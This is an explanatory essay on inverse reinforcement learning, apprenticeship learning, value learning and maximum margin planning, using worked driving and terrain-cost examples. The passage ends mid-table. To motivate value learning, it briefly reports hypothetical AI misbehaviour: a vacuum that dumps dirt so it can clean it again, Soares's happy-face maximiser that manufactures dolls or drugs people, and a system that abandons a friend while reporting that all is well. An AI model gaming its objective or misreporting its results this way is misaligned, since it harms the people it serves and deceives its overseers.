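# Learning Human Values from Human Behaviour: Apprenticeship Learning, Maximum Margin Planning and Their Limits

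## What does it mean to learn an objective from a person's choices?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out someone's goals from their actions. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it as inferring an agent's reward function from the agent's policy or observed behaviour. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation a number for how good it is. The agent is usually a person, whom older papers call the expert, though "demonstrator" is clearer. The learner is a computer program that then uses the inferred reward. Driving a car is a common example, and it also shows why IRL is useful.

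People who drive well trade off many things. They keep a safe distance from the car ahead, stay well away from pedestrians, hold a reasonable speed, avoid changing lanes too often, and may slightly prefer the middle lane. To make a machine drive this way by maximising a reward, a programmer would have to put a weight on every one of these. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) said they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently write down a reward function for "driving well". They acknowledged in a footnote that the objective may be easy to state in English, as perhaps drivers maximise only their "personal happiness". But it is hard to express happiness as a function of the states of the road, which is what a learning algorithm would need. They reported that in practice engineers tweak the reward by hand until the behaviour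 looks right, and they judged this a significant barrier to the wider use of reinforcement learning.

Rewards written by hand can also go wrong in ways that become obvious only afterwards. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose objective is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its dirt container, its best plan is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. The objective should have been a clean floor. Any owner would see that the robot was misbehaving and could show it how to clean a room, without having thought about how to phrase the goal. The field tries to exploit this gap between knowing good behaviour and being able to state its objective.

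### A driving problem in miniature

Most work on IRL describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). For example, a car might be behind a slow lorry on a two-lane motorway. A *state* is a situation the car can be in, which here is behind the lorry, in the fast lane, or back in the slow lane with a clear road ahead. At each step the driver chooses an *action*, either staying in lane or changing lane. The MDP also contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. To keep the example simple, each action has only one possible outcome in each state. Changing lane takes the car from behind the lorry to the fast lane, and from the fast lane to the clear road, while staying in lane leaves it in the same state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there.

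A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. For example, "stay behind the lorry" and "overtake, then pull back in" are two different policies.

To compare them we need a reward, which IRL researchers commonly build from *features*, measured properties of a state. Suppose the two features are whether the car is at cruising speed and whether it is in the slow lane, each counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, and this driver gives the first a weight of 0.6 and the second a weight of 0.3. The reward of a state is the weighted sum of its features, which Abbeel and Ng write as R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of the state's features and w is the list of weights.

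| State | At cruising speed | In the slow lane | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the lorry | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| In the fast lane | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Clear road ahead | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The last ingredient is the *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. The value of a policy is the discounted total of all the rewards it brings. Staying behind the lorry for ever brings a reward of 0.3 at every step, for a discounted total of 3. Overtaking brings 0.3 now, 0.6 at the next step and 0.9 at every step after that, for a discounted total of 8.13.

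Reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and searches for the policy with the highest value, which on this road is to overtake. IRL starts from a record of the driver overtaking and searches for the weights in the reward function. The learner also knows the states, the actions, how each action changes the state, and the discount factor, but it can't find the weights without some assumption about how drivers get from what they want to what they do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model. The simplest one is that the driver follows the best policy. If so, the overtaking rules out, for instance, a driver who cares only about being in the slow lane, since such a driver would do better to stay behind the lorry. Abbeel and Ng make a weaker assumption, that the expert is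 trying to maximise some weighted sum of known features, "without necessarily succeeding".

### Copying the driver or inferring the objective

A more direct way to learn from a demonstration is to copy it. *Behaviour cloning* uses the recorded pairs of states and actions to train a model to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. Lecture notes from Stanford University divide imitation learning into methods that imitate the expert's policy directly and methods that first learn the expert's reward function, then use it to find a policy. On the motorway, a cloned policy would contain the rule "behind a lorry, change lane" but nothing about whether speed or lanes are good or bad.

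Cloning the expert's behaviour is enough for many purposes, and it takes less work. It doesn't need features chosen to make up a reward, a model of how the road responds to each action, or reinforcement learning to turn a reward back into behaviour. It works less well when circumstances change. Abbeel and Ng mention an earlier robot arm that learned to follow a demonstrated movement under a penalty for straying from it. This suits a task where the goal is to follow that path. On a highway, a car that blindly retraced the expert's path would soon hit something, because the traffic is different every time.

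They argue for learning the reward instead because all of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If the driver's weights are known, a planner can work out how to handle a broken-down bus or a closed lane that never came up in the demonstrations. But this argument applies to the correct reward, and the reward a learner infers may not transfer as well.

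### From skills to values

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in a three-page extended abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Ng and Russell gave the first three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Two are for a learner that knows the demonstrator's entire policy, and the third is for the more realistic case in which the learner has only a finite number of recorded runs. They also named two possible uses, which were to acquire skilled behaviour from an expert and to find out what reward a "natural system", such as an animal or a person, is maximising. Abbeel and Ng (2004) took up the first use.

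Interest in the second grew from a different worry, about machines much more capable than people. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that a reinforcement learning agent can only have the goal of maximising its expected rewards, that this isn't what humans want, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent of this kind would often act in ways that conflict with our goals. He proposed "value learners" instead. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Value Learning*, such an agent has a pool of possible utility functions (a utility function scores outcomes, much as a reward function scores states) and gives each a probability based on everything it has observed so far. It then evaluates each option by its average utility across the pool, weighted by those probabilities.

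Dewey's scheme works only if the designers specify what counts as evidence about the unknown utility function. IRL can be read as one way to do this, with people's behaviour as the evidence.

*Value learning* has since become the general name for having an AI system learn what people value, instead of giving it a hand-written objective. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the fullest argument that hand-written objectives are inadequate. In one of his examples, the researcher Bill Hibbard proposed in 2001 to train a recogniser of happy faces, voices and gestures, then build a system that acts to produce many of them. Soares objects that the easiest way to score highly would be to manufacture vast numbers of small animatronic dolls that set off the recogniser (Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw). If the designer required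 the emotions to come from real humans, the system could score well by drugging them. If drugs were also forbidden, the next-best plan might be to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. Each new rule blocks one strategy, but the system still maximises the same count, because its goal contains no information about the other things people care about.

His alternative rests on an analogy with image recognition. Nobody can write down a formal test for whether a video contains a cat, but engineers can train programs to recognise cats from examples, and perhaps programs can learn values the same way. The analogy is helpful but limited, because people can easily label a cat picture correctly, and it is much less clear what would count as a correctly labelled example of human value. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, complains that no satisfactory definition of human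 values exists for such a system to aim at.

Russell later presented IRL as a possible way to build machines that share enough of our values to be safe. He wrote in 2015, in answer to the website Edge's annual question, that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions", and he imagined a household robot that learns what its owner wants by watching someone make the morning coffee. He didn't think this would be easy, since people are inconsistent and weak-willed, but he took some comfort from the quantity of evidence, which includes most of what people have written or filmed.

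### Performing as well as someone, and knowing what they want

The driving research and the value learning proposals use the same mathematics for different purposes. Skalse and Abate write that when IRL is used for imitation, it doesn't fundamentally matter whether the inferred preferences are the demonstrator's real ones, as long as they help the machine imitate. But if the purpose is to understand what a person wants, the inferred preferences have to capture the person's true intentions as faithfully as possible.

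On the motorway, a learner can match the driver's performance without recovering the driver's weights. Suppose the learner swaps the two weights, putting 0.3 on cruising speed and 0.6 on the slow lane. Overtaking is still the best policy, at 8.16 against 6 for staying put, so the learner drives exactly as the driver does. As long as the learner assumes that the driver simply follows the best policy, nothing the driver does on this road can reveal the mistake.

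Suppose the car is now behind an endless column of lorries, so that pulling out means staying in the fast lane. The driver, who cares more about speed, would pull out, for a value of 5.7 instead of 3. The learner stays behind the lorries for ever, because the swapped weights give 6 for staying and only 3.3 for pulling out. The inferred reward did no harm on the road where the learner acquired it, but it leads to the wrong choice here. Skalse and Abate prove a similar general result for the behavioural models in common use. The remaining ambiguity about the reward does no harm while the learner stays in the same environment, but the reward is not guaranteed to transfer safely to a new one. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) makes this difficulty part of the problem. An agent acts for a person in a sequence of tasks, receives a demonstration each time its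 behaviour falls short of what the person would have done, and has to keep the number of these failures small.

Matching a driver's performance and learning the driver's objective can differ even when the road stays the same. If a driver habitually follows too closely, a learner that does the same has matched the driver's performance, but a learner that concludes that the driver *likes* being a metre from the next bumper has probably misread the driver. What a learner should do with a reward it has learned also depends on its role. An apprentice driver can adopt the expert's objective as its own, but a household robot that did so would end up wanting coffee for itself. Russell is explicit that the robot should learn that its owner's coffee is worth making. Soares adds a harder case, in which an operator asks a system to take a friend into hiding. The system could save resources by abandoning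 the friend somewhere dangerous and reporting that all is well. An operator who trusts the report may be more content than after an honest rescue, but would be appalled to learn the truth. The operator cares about the friend, and Soares argues that existing formal versions of IRL don't fully capture preferences about things the person never gets to observe.

The first aim is also much easier to check. We can tell whether a machine drives as well as a person by watching both of them drive. Checking whether it has recovered what the person wants would require the true reward function, which is known only in simulations, where the experimenter chose it. IRL is used precisely because that function is unknown. Abbeel and Ng call one step of their algorithm an inverse reinforcement learning step, but they promise only performance close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward,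 and they say outright that the algorithm may never recover that reward.

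## How does apprenticeship learning match an expert whose reward is unknown?

Abbeel and Ng have the learner match the expert driver on quantities it can measure, called a policy's *feature expectations*. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value whatever the reward weights are, so the learner can perform as well as the driver without knowing the reward.

### Feature expectations

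On the motorway with the slow lorry, a car that stays behind it for ever has discounted totals of 0 for cruising speed and 10 for the slow lane. A car that overtakes has totals of 9 and 9.1. These pairs, (0, 10) and (9, 9.1), are the feature expectations of the two policies. Multiplying the second pair by the driver's weights and adding the results gives 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 9.1 = 8.13, the same value as adding up the discounted rewards step by step.

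In general, the feature expectations of a policy π are

μ(π) = E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)],

where φ(s_t) is the list of features of the state at step t and E is the average over everything that might happen when following π. If the reward is w · φ(s), the value of the policy is

E[Σ γ^t w · φ(s_t)] = w · E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w · μ(π).

The weights factor out of the sum because they are the same at every step. The remaining factor, μ(π), depends on the policy and the road but not on what the driver wants.

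Now suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, written μ_E. The difference in value between the two is

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second holds because Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. This assumption restricts little, since scaling a reward up or down doesn't change which policy is best. The bound holds for every allowed w, so it holds for the driver's true weights even if they are unknown. A recent textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), also concludes that matching the expert's feature expectations is enough, without recovering the true weights.

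The learner estimates μ_E by averaging the discounted feature totals over the recorded demonstrations. When the features depend only on the state, the recordings need to include the states the driver passed through but not the driver's actions. The recordings can also be short, because with γ = 0.9, cutting each one off after 44 steps changes a feature's total by less than 0.1.

All of this assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features listed in advance. If the driver also cares about something the list omits, such as a smooth ride, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error this causes in any state's reward. A designer could make any reward expressible by giving every combination of state and action its own feature, but then the number of features and the number of demonstrations the theory requires would both be enormous. According to Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic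 Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, the case for the assumption is that people find it hard to describe a reward correctly but much easier to name the features it depends on. That is plausible for driving but much less obvious for human values in general, where deciding which features to list may be most of the problem.

### The max-margin loop

The learner still has to find a policy with the right feature expectations, and there are too many policies to try them all. With two actions and only 100 states, there are 2^100 deterministic policies. Abbeel and Ng search by guessing a reward, finding the best policy for it, and using the result to make a better guess.

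1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin t.
3. If t is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, compute its feature expectations, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step. It maximises t subject to w · μ_E ≥ w · μ(j) + t for every policy j in the collection. The margin t is the same for every policy, whereas maximum margin planning requires a larger margin for plans that differ more from the expert's. The expert and the policies are points in a space with one dimension per feature. The weights point from the nearest mixture of the known policies towards the expert, and t is the distance between that mixture and the expert. Abbeel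 and Ng note that this is the same calculation as training a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points, with the expert in one group and the learner's policies in the other.

Step 4 makes progress because the expert's own policy is one of the policies available in the MDP, so the best policy for the guessed weights must score at least as well on them as the expert does. Once that policy is in the collection, the expert no longer outscores every collected policy on those weights, and the learner has to look for different weights on which the expert does.

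When the loop stops, the learner has a collection of policies, and for any allowed weights at least one of them comes within ε of the expert. Which one depends on the true weights, which are unknown. Abbeel and Ng offer two solutions. The designer can examine the policies and choose an acceptable one, and they show that with k features the designer never needs to examine more than k + 1. Alternatively, the learner can mix the policies by drawing one at random at the start of each run and following it to the end. With suitable probabilities, the mixture's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, so the bound on value applies to the mixture.

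### A worked example with three lanes

Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler *projection* version, which replaces the optimisation in step 2 with a geometric calculation. It compares the expert with a single running mixture of policies instead of with every policy separately. The guessed weights are the expert's feature expectations minus the mixture's. The learner finds the best policy for those weights, then moves the mixture along the straight line towards that policy, to the point closest to the expert.

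Suppose a car joins an empty three-lane motorway. The two features are whether the car is in the fast lane and whether it is in the middle lane, and the feature expectations are scaled to give the (discounted) share of the journey spent in each. Keeping to the fast lane gives (1, 0), keeping to the middle lane gives (0, 1) and keeping to the slow lane gives (0, 0). The expert spends 60% of the journey in the fast lane, 30% in the middle lane and 10% in the slow lane, which gives (0.6, 0.3). The learner's first policy is to keep to the slow lane.

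| Round | Guessed weights (fast, middle) | Best policy for them | Mixture afterwards | Distance to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | (0, 0) | 0.67 |
| 1 | (0.60, 0.30) | Fast lane | (0.60, 0) | 0.30 |
| 2 | (0, 0.30) | Middle lane | (0.47, 0.22) | 0.15 |
| 3 | (0.13, 0.08) | Fast lane | (0.55, 0.19) | 0.12 |
| 4 | (0.05, 0.11) | Middle lane | (0.51, 0.24) | 0.10 |

In round 1, the learner spends too little time in both lanes, but the shortfall is larger in the fast lane, so the best policy is to drive in the fast lane. The nearest point to the expert on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) is (0.6, 0). This mixture matches the expert's share of time in the fast lane but includes no time in the middle lane, so in round 2 all the weight falls on the middle lane. Moving towards the middle lane reduces the time in the fast lane, and the learner has to add some back in round 3.

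The distance falls in every round, but the guessed weights keep changing. They favour the fast lane, then the middle lane, then the fast lane again, because they measure what the mixture still lacks. If someone stopped the program and took its latest weights as the driver's preferences, the answer would depend on the round.

If the fast lane is worth w₁, the middle lane w₂ and the slow lane 0, the driver's value is 0.6w₁ + 0.3w₂ + 0.1 × 0. This is a weighted average of the three lane values, so it can equal the largest of them only if all three are the same. The driver's behaviour is therefore optimal only if w₁ = w₂ = 0, meaning that the driver doesn't care about lanes. A method that looked for a reward that made the driver optimal could find only this one. The projection method still matches the driver, and a mixture of 60% fast lane, 30% middle lane and 10% slow lane does so exactly.

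*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes the same situation geometrically. The feature expectations a learner can achieve form a solid shape with flat sides, here a triangle with the three lanes at its corners. If an expert is optimal for some reward that distinguishes between the policies, the expert's feature expectations lie on the boundary, but this driver's lie inside.

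For any given weights, some single lane is at least as good as the final mixture, so a planner given any of the guessed weights would pick one lane and stay there. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, prove more generally that for some goals defined by how often an agent visits each state, no fixed reward has a set of best policies that matches the goal. Abbeel and Ng set out to learn a reward because it should transfer, but on this road their method produces a good imitation of the driver and no reward that could be used on another road.

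The match also covers only what the features measure. The mixture picks a lane at the start and keeps it for the whole journey, while the driver may have kept changing lanes and still have the same feature expectations. If the driver dislikes changing lanes, someone has to add lane changes to the list of features.

### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

For both versions, Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop stops after at most

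O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where k is the number of features and O(·) leaves out a constant factor. The proof shows that each round shrinks the distance to the expert by at least a fixed proportion for as long as the distance is greater than ε. Later work improved on this. Syed and Schapire recast the problem as a game between the learner and an opponent who chooses the reward, and reduced the dependence on the number of features from k log k to log k. The 2019 paper by Zahavy and colleagues shows that the projection version is a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, an optimisation technique from 1956, and that a small change makes the number of rounds grow only with log(1/ε).

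The three-lane example shows why the change helps. The expert spends 10% of the journey in the slow lane, but after four rounds the mixture still gives it 24%, because the learner started there and each round only reduces that lane's share. Zahavy and colleagues add "away steps", which take weight directly off an unhelpful policy. The max-margin version avoids the problem by recomputing the weights of all the policies each round. On this road it would find the fast lane, then the middle lane, and stop after two rounds with a perfect match.

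Zahavy and colleagues prove in their 2021 paper that the max-margin version has a better theoretical convergence rate than the projection version. They also say that Abbeel and Ng had observed this in practice, but Abbeel and Ng reported that the two versions converged at similar speeds, with the projection version slightly ahead.

The number of demonstrations matters more to a human teacher, who has to supply them. Abbeel and Ng prove that

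m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k / δ)

demonstrations are enough for the learner to come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula. A bigger road network needs no more demonstrations as long as the list of features stays the same, because the learner estimates k totals instead of an action for each state. The formula is cautious, however. With 64 features, 95% confidence and an allowed shortfall of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, it asks for about 100,000 demonstrations. The experiments needed far fewer.

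Abbeel and Ng ended their paper by suggesting that a linear program (a standard type of optimisation problem with fast solvers) might replace the loop. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) developed this idea in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*. The program's variables are the discounted numbers of times the learner takes each action in each state, constrained to be consistent with how the environment works. A single call to a solver finds these numbers, and dividing each action's number by the total for its state gives the probability that the learner takes that action there. The result is one ordinary policy instead of a mixture. On a 128 by 128 grid, this method reached 95% of the expert's value in 80 seconds, compared with 308 seconds for the fastest version of Syed and Schapire's game-based algorithm, but it did worse than that algorithm when the expert was far from optimal.

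### The gridworld test

Abbeel and Ng's first experiment also used a grid of 128 by 128 squares. The learner could move in four directions, but 30% of moves failed and sent it in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 regions and gave each region one feature, which was 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. About one region in ten carried a reward of random size. The expert was a program that followed the best policy for the true reward.

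Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with three simple ways of copying the expert. The first repeated the expert's action in any square where it had seen the expert and moved at random everywhere else. The other two applied a single rule throughout each region, either taking the expert's most common action there or choosing actions at random with the expert's frequencies. Apprenticeship learning approached the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. The first method needed far more, and the other two never reached that level because one rule per region was too crude to capture what the expert was doing. When Abbeel and Ng specified in advance which regions carried a reward, their algorithm needed even fewer demonstrations.

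The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of apprenticeship learning. The apprenticeship learning algorithm had an exact model of how the grid responded to each move, so it could plan a route through squares that the expert had never visited. The copying methods did not use this model, and moving randomly in unfamiliar squares is about the weakest form of copying there is. The experiment does support the more limited claim that a short list of features lets a learner generalise from a few examples if the list is right, as it was here by construction.

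### Five ways to drive

In the second experiment, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, so avoiding a collision sometimes meant leaving the road. Of the 15 features, five recorded the car's lane (including the verge on either side) and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in the same lane. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each style, and then the researchers picked a policy by inspection.

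The "nice" driver avoided collisions above all and preferred the right-hand lane. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. A third driver used the right-hand lane and left the road to avoid cars. A fourth drove on the verge and returned to the right-hand lane to hit them. The last driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. Abbeel and Ng report the following collision figures, which can be read as shares of driving time, and the weight on collisions that produced each learned policy.

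| Style | Collisions, demonstrator | Collisions, learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane, nice | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
| Middle lane | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

The learner copied the driver who hit cars on purpose as readily as the careful one. It spent 13% of its time in collisions, slightly more than the person it was imitating. This follows from the bound, which applies equally to all reward weights, including those of a driver who wants collisions. The nasty policy matched the demonstrator less closely in its choice of lane. The demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and 47% in the right-hand lane, while the learner spent 32% in the middle and 58% on the right. A single policy picked by eye doesn't have to match every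 feature as the mixture does.

Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make intuitive sense, even though their theory guarantees nothing about them. The nice driver's weights are negative for collisions and for both verges, and largest for the right-hand lane. The middle-lane driver is the exception. Someone who ignores other cars should have a weight of zero on hitting them, but the algorithm's weight was slightly positive, at 0.0094. Taken literally, this means that the driver slightly prefers hitting cars to avoiding them. The weight is much smaller than the 0.8126 on the middle lane, and it did no harm on this road, where the learner hit cars about as often as the demonstrator did. The same driver's weights are −0.28 for the left-hand lane and −0.51 for the right, although the instruction to stay in the middle favoured neither side.

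Since none of the styles had a specified true reward, Abbeel and Ng couldn't score the results and relied on videos and the feature totals. They concluded that the algorithm could "qualitatively" mimic every style. It had one demonstration of each, while the formula gives about 19,000 for 15 features with the same tolerances as before. Syed and Schapire later pointed out that the theorem guarantees that the apprentice will do almost as well as the expert, "but also almost as badly". When they had the projection version learn from a driver who went as slowly as possible while trying to hit cars and leave the road, the driver and the learner both had 2.23 collisions a second.

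Later driving research still builds cost functions from weighted features, and still has trouble using the learned weights unchanged. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) fits its weights to recordings of people driving pairs of vehicles, but its planner uses different values for several of them. The fit ranks possible movements at a single instant, so it misses problems that build up over a run, such as the two vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place. Feature expectations add up over the entire run, so they would capture these problems if a feature recorded them.

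### A classifier and an imitator

The weights needn't be the driver's, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offers another way to interpret them in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post from his blog on AI control. He reads step 2 of the loop as training a classifier to distinguish the human from every policy the learner has found so far, and step 4 as looking for a policy that the classifier labels as human. Abbeel and Ng call the classifier a reward function. Christiano accepts that name but prefers "classifier" because it is less loaded, since the function needn't be the reward that anyone cares about.

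This fits the three-lane example. In round 2, all the weight was on the middle lane because only time spent there distinguished the driver from the mixture. It also plausibly explains the 0.0094. A driver who ignores traffic at 25 metres per second hits cars more often than many other policies would, so collisions are weak evidence that this driver is at the wheel.

Christiano concludes that the method directly imitates the expert, although it uses reinforcement learning as a tool. He says it will never do better than the expert and "will reproduce every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstration. This is right about the mixture, whose value can't differ from the expert's by more than ε in either direction, but too strong for the collection of policies from which a designer may choose. If the three-lane driver preferred the fast lane and left it only through inattention, the policy of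 staying there would be in the collection and would do better than the driver.

His reading also shows that the proof assumes the learner can do whatever the expert can. Suppose a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star and the learner can't work out how to. The classifier may then learn to label whoever collects a star as human. A learner trained to satisfy this classifier may chase stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched the person's score. Christiano suggests that the person look at what the classifier has learned, stop collecting stars, and provide new demonstrations that the learner can match. He concedes that this will be much harder when people and machines play in completely different ways.

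*Mimicry and meeting halfway*, an earlier Arbital post, compares the classifier to the discriminator in adversarial training, where one model produces imitations and another learns to tell them from the real thing. Much of the later work on imitation took this form. The best-known example, generative adversarial imitation learning (Ho and Ermon, 2016), replaces the linear classifier with a more flexible learned one. In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) return to matching feature totals, but their program learns the features instead of taking a list from a designer. Their weights are the expert's totals minus the learner's, as in the projection version. They call this vector a "witness" because it describes the reward that most clearly distinguishes the expert from the learner. From a single demonstration without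 recorded actions, their method scored 16% higher on average than its competitors across ten simulated control tasks.

Christiano sees an advantage in treating the reward as a means of imitation. In Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, he contrasts a "liberal" learner, which tries to uncover the expert's actual goals and pursue them, with a "conservative" one, which aims to do at least as well as the expert under every reward in some large class. Abbeel and Ng's method is conservative. The liberal learner might act quite differently from the expert, and whether this was an improvement would depend on its having inferred the right goals. Christiano says he isn't willing to trust value inference to judge policies wildly different from the expert's. His caution limits machines to tasks that a person can perform in substantially the same way.

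## How does maximum margin planning turn example routes into costs?

A robot that crosses open country needs costs it can use on ground where nobody has driven before, and Abbeel and Ng's method doesn't reliably supply them. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, set out to learn such costs from example routes. Outdoor robots commonly had a perception system that divided the ground into cells and measured features of each, such as slope and vegetation, and a planner that searched for the route from start to goal with the lowest total cost. Engineers usually worked out by hand how to turn the features into costs.

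Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, describe how hard it was to set terrain costs for Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road robot. The engineers had to decide, for example, how far Crusher should push through dense vegetation to avoid a small ditch. Labelling each patch of ground as passable or impassable made the robot take either too many risks or too few. Many features, such as a bluish colour, had no obvious relation to cost, and any change to the perception system could mean tuning the costs again.

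It is much easier to draw a sensible route on a satellite photograph than to set the costs by hand. Maximum margin planning takes a set of routes from a demonstrator, whom Ratliff and colleagues call the teacher. Each route has its own map, start and goal. The method looks for a single set of costs under which the planner would have chosen all of these routes. Because the costs depend on the map's features rather than on specific places, the robot can plan on a map it has never seen.

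### Cheaper than every other route

Let f(p) be the feature totals along a route p, so that the route's cost is w · f(p). The teacher's route e should cost no more than any other route between the same two points, but weights of zero satisfy this requirement because they make every route cost nothing.

Ratliff and colleagues therefore require the teacher's route to cost less than any other route p by at least a *loss* L(p), which measures how far p departs from the teacher's route. The simplest loss is the number of cells on p that the teacher didn't visit. A route that strays by one cell then needs to cost only a little more than the teacher's, while one that goes a completely different way must cost a lot more.

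In its simplest form, the method chooses the weights w and a number ζ_i for each of N examples to minimise

(λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/N) Σ ζ_i

subject to, for every example i and every other route p on the same map,

w · f(e_i) ≤ w · f(p) − L_i(p) + ζ_i.

The first term keeps the weights small. Without it, the margin would be meaningless, because multiplying all the weights by a large enough number would make even a slight cost advantage for the teacher's route meet any margin. The numbers ζ_i, called *slack*, let an example miss its margin, for a penalty, when no weights satisfy every constraint. The designer chooses λ, which sets how much small weights matter compared with slack.

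The slack on an example is also an upper bound on the loss of the route the robot would take. If the planner chooses some route p over the teacher's route e, then w · f(p) ≤ w · f(e), and the constraint can hold only if the slack is at least L(p). Reducing the slack therefore lowers the bound on that loss.

### A detour around the grass

Suppose the teacher drives across 6 road cells instead of taking a shortcut that uses 1 of those road cells and 3 cells of grass. Road costs 1, the lowest cost the designer allows (common planners such as A* need costs above zero). If grass costs g, the teacher's route is at least as cheap as the shortcut when

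6 ≤ 1 + 3g, so g ≥ 1.67.

The shortcut has three cells that the teacher didn't visit, for a loss of 3. With the margin, the condition becomes

6 ≤ 1 + 3g − 3, so g ≥ 2.67.

When λ is small, the method sets the cost of grass at 2.67, the lowest value that meets the condition. The extra 1 comes from the designer's loss, not from any dislike of grass the teacher has shown. If the designer counted 2 for each wrong cell, grass would have to cost 3.67, even though the teacher's route was the same. Ratliff and colleagues found that a smoother loss, which treats nearby routes as almost correct, worked somewhat better. If such a loss counted a half for each grass cell, the same route would give grass a cost of 2.17.

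The result also depends on the minimum cost. If road cost 0.1 and the loss were still 3, grass would cost 1.17, nearly twelve times as much as road. Because the cost of road is fixed on this map, changing the loss alone changes how far the robot will drive to avoid a cell of grass. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which applies IRL to language models, calls a constant margin arbitrary because it can be rescaled along with the weights without affecting the solution, but the fixed cost of road prevents that rescaling here.

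This can lead to a wrong choice on a new map. A teacher for whom each cell of grass costs 2 would have taken the demonstrated route, which costs 6, over the shortcut, which costs 7. On the new map, the same teacher would cross three cells of grass, at a cost of 6, to avoid seven cells of road, at a cost of 7. A robot that sets the cost of grass at 2.67 would stay on the road, because by its estimate crossing the grass costs 8.

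The margin makes the robot less sensitive to small errors. With a grass cost of 1.67, the two routes on the training map cost the same, and a slight error in sensing could send the robot across the grass. Ratliff and colleagues suggest that a designer can also use the loss to mark some cells as poor choices, which forces a larger margin against them, or can require one kind of ground to cost at least twice as much as another. They describe these as ways to give the learner expert knowledge that the examples don't contain.

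### Planning on an altered map

A map has too many routes to check each constraint separately. But if the teacher's route meets the constraint for the route with the lowest cost minus loss, it meets all the others. Because the loss adds up cell by cell, the program can subtract each cell's loss from its cost to make a *loss-augmented* map. An ordinary planner can then find the route with the lowest total on this map, which is the one to check. Training repeats four steps.

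1. Compute the cost of every cell from the current weights and subtract its loss.
2. Find the cheapest route on this altered map.
3. Compare its feature totals with those of the teacher's route. Raise the weights of features that the planned route has more of, and lower the weights of features that the teacher's route has more of.
4. Shrink all the weights slightly, and bring any cost that has fallen below the minimum back up to it.

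The subtraction lowers the costs of the wrong cells during training. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell compare this to a student who practises on hard problems and then finds simple ones easier. A planner that finds the teacher's route when every alternative has a reduced cost should also find it when the original costs are restored.

On the map with the shortcut, suppose road and grass both start at a cost of 1 and the step size is 0.1. The planned route has three more grass cells than the teacher's and five fewer road cells, so each step adds 0.3 to the cost of grass. It would also subtract 0.5 from the cost of road, but that is already at its minimum. The teacher's route always costs 6. The table leaves out the slight shrinking in step 4.

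| Steps taken | Cost of grass | Cost of shortcut | Cost minus loss | Route on altered map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | Shortcut |
| 1 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 1.9 | Shortcut |
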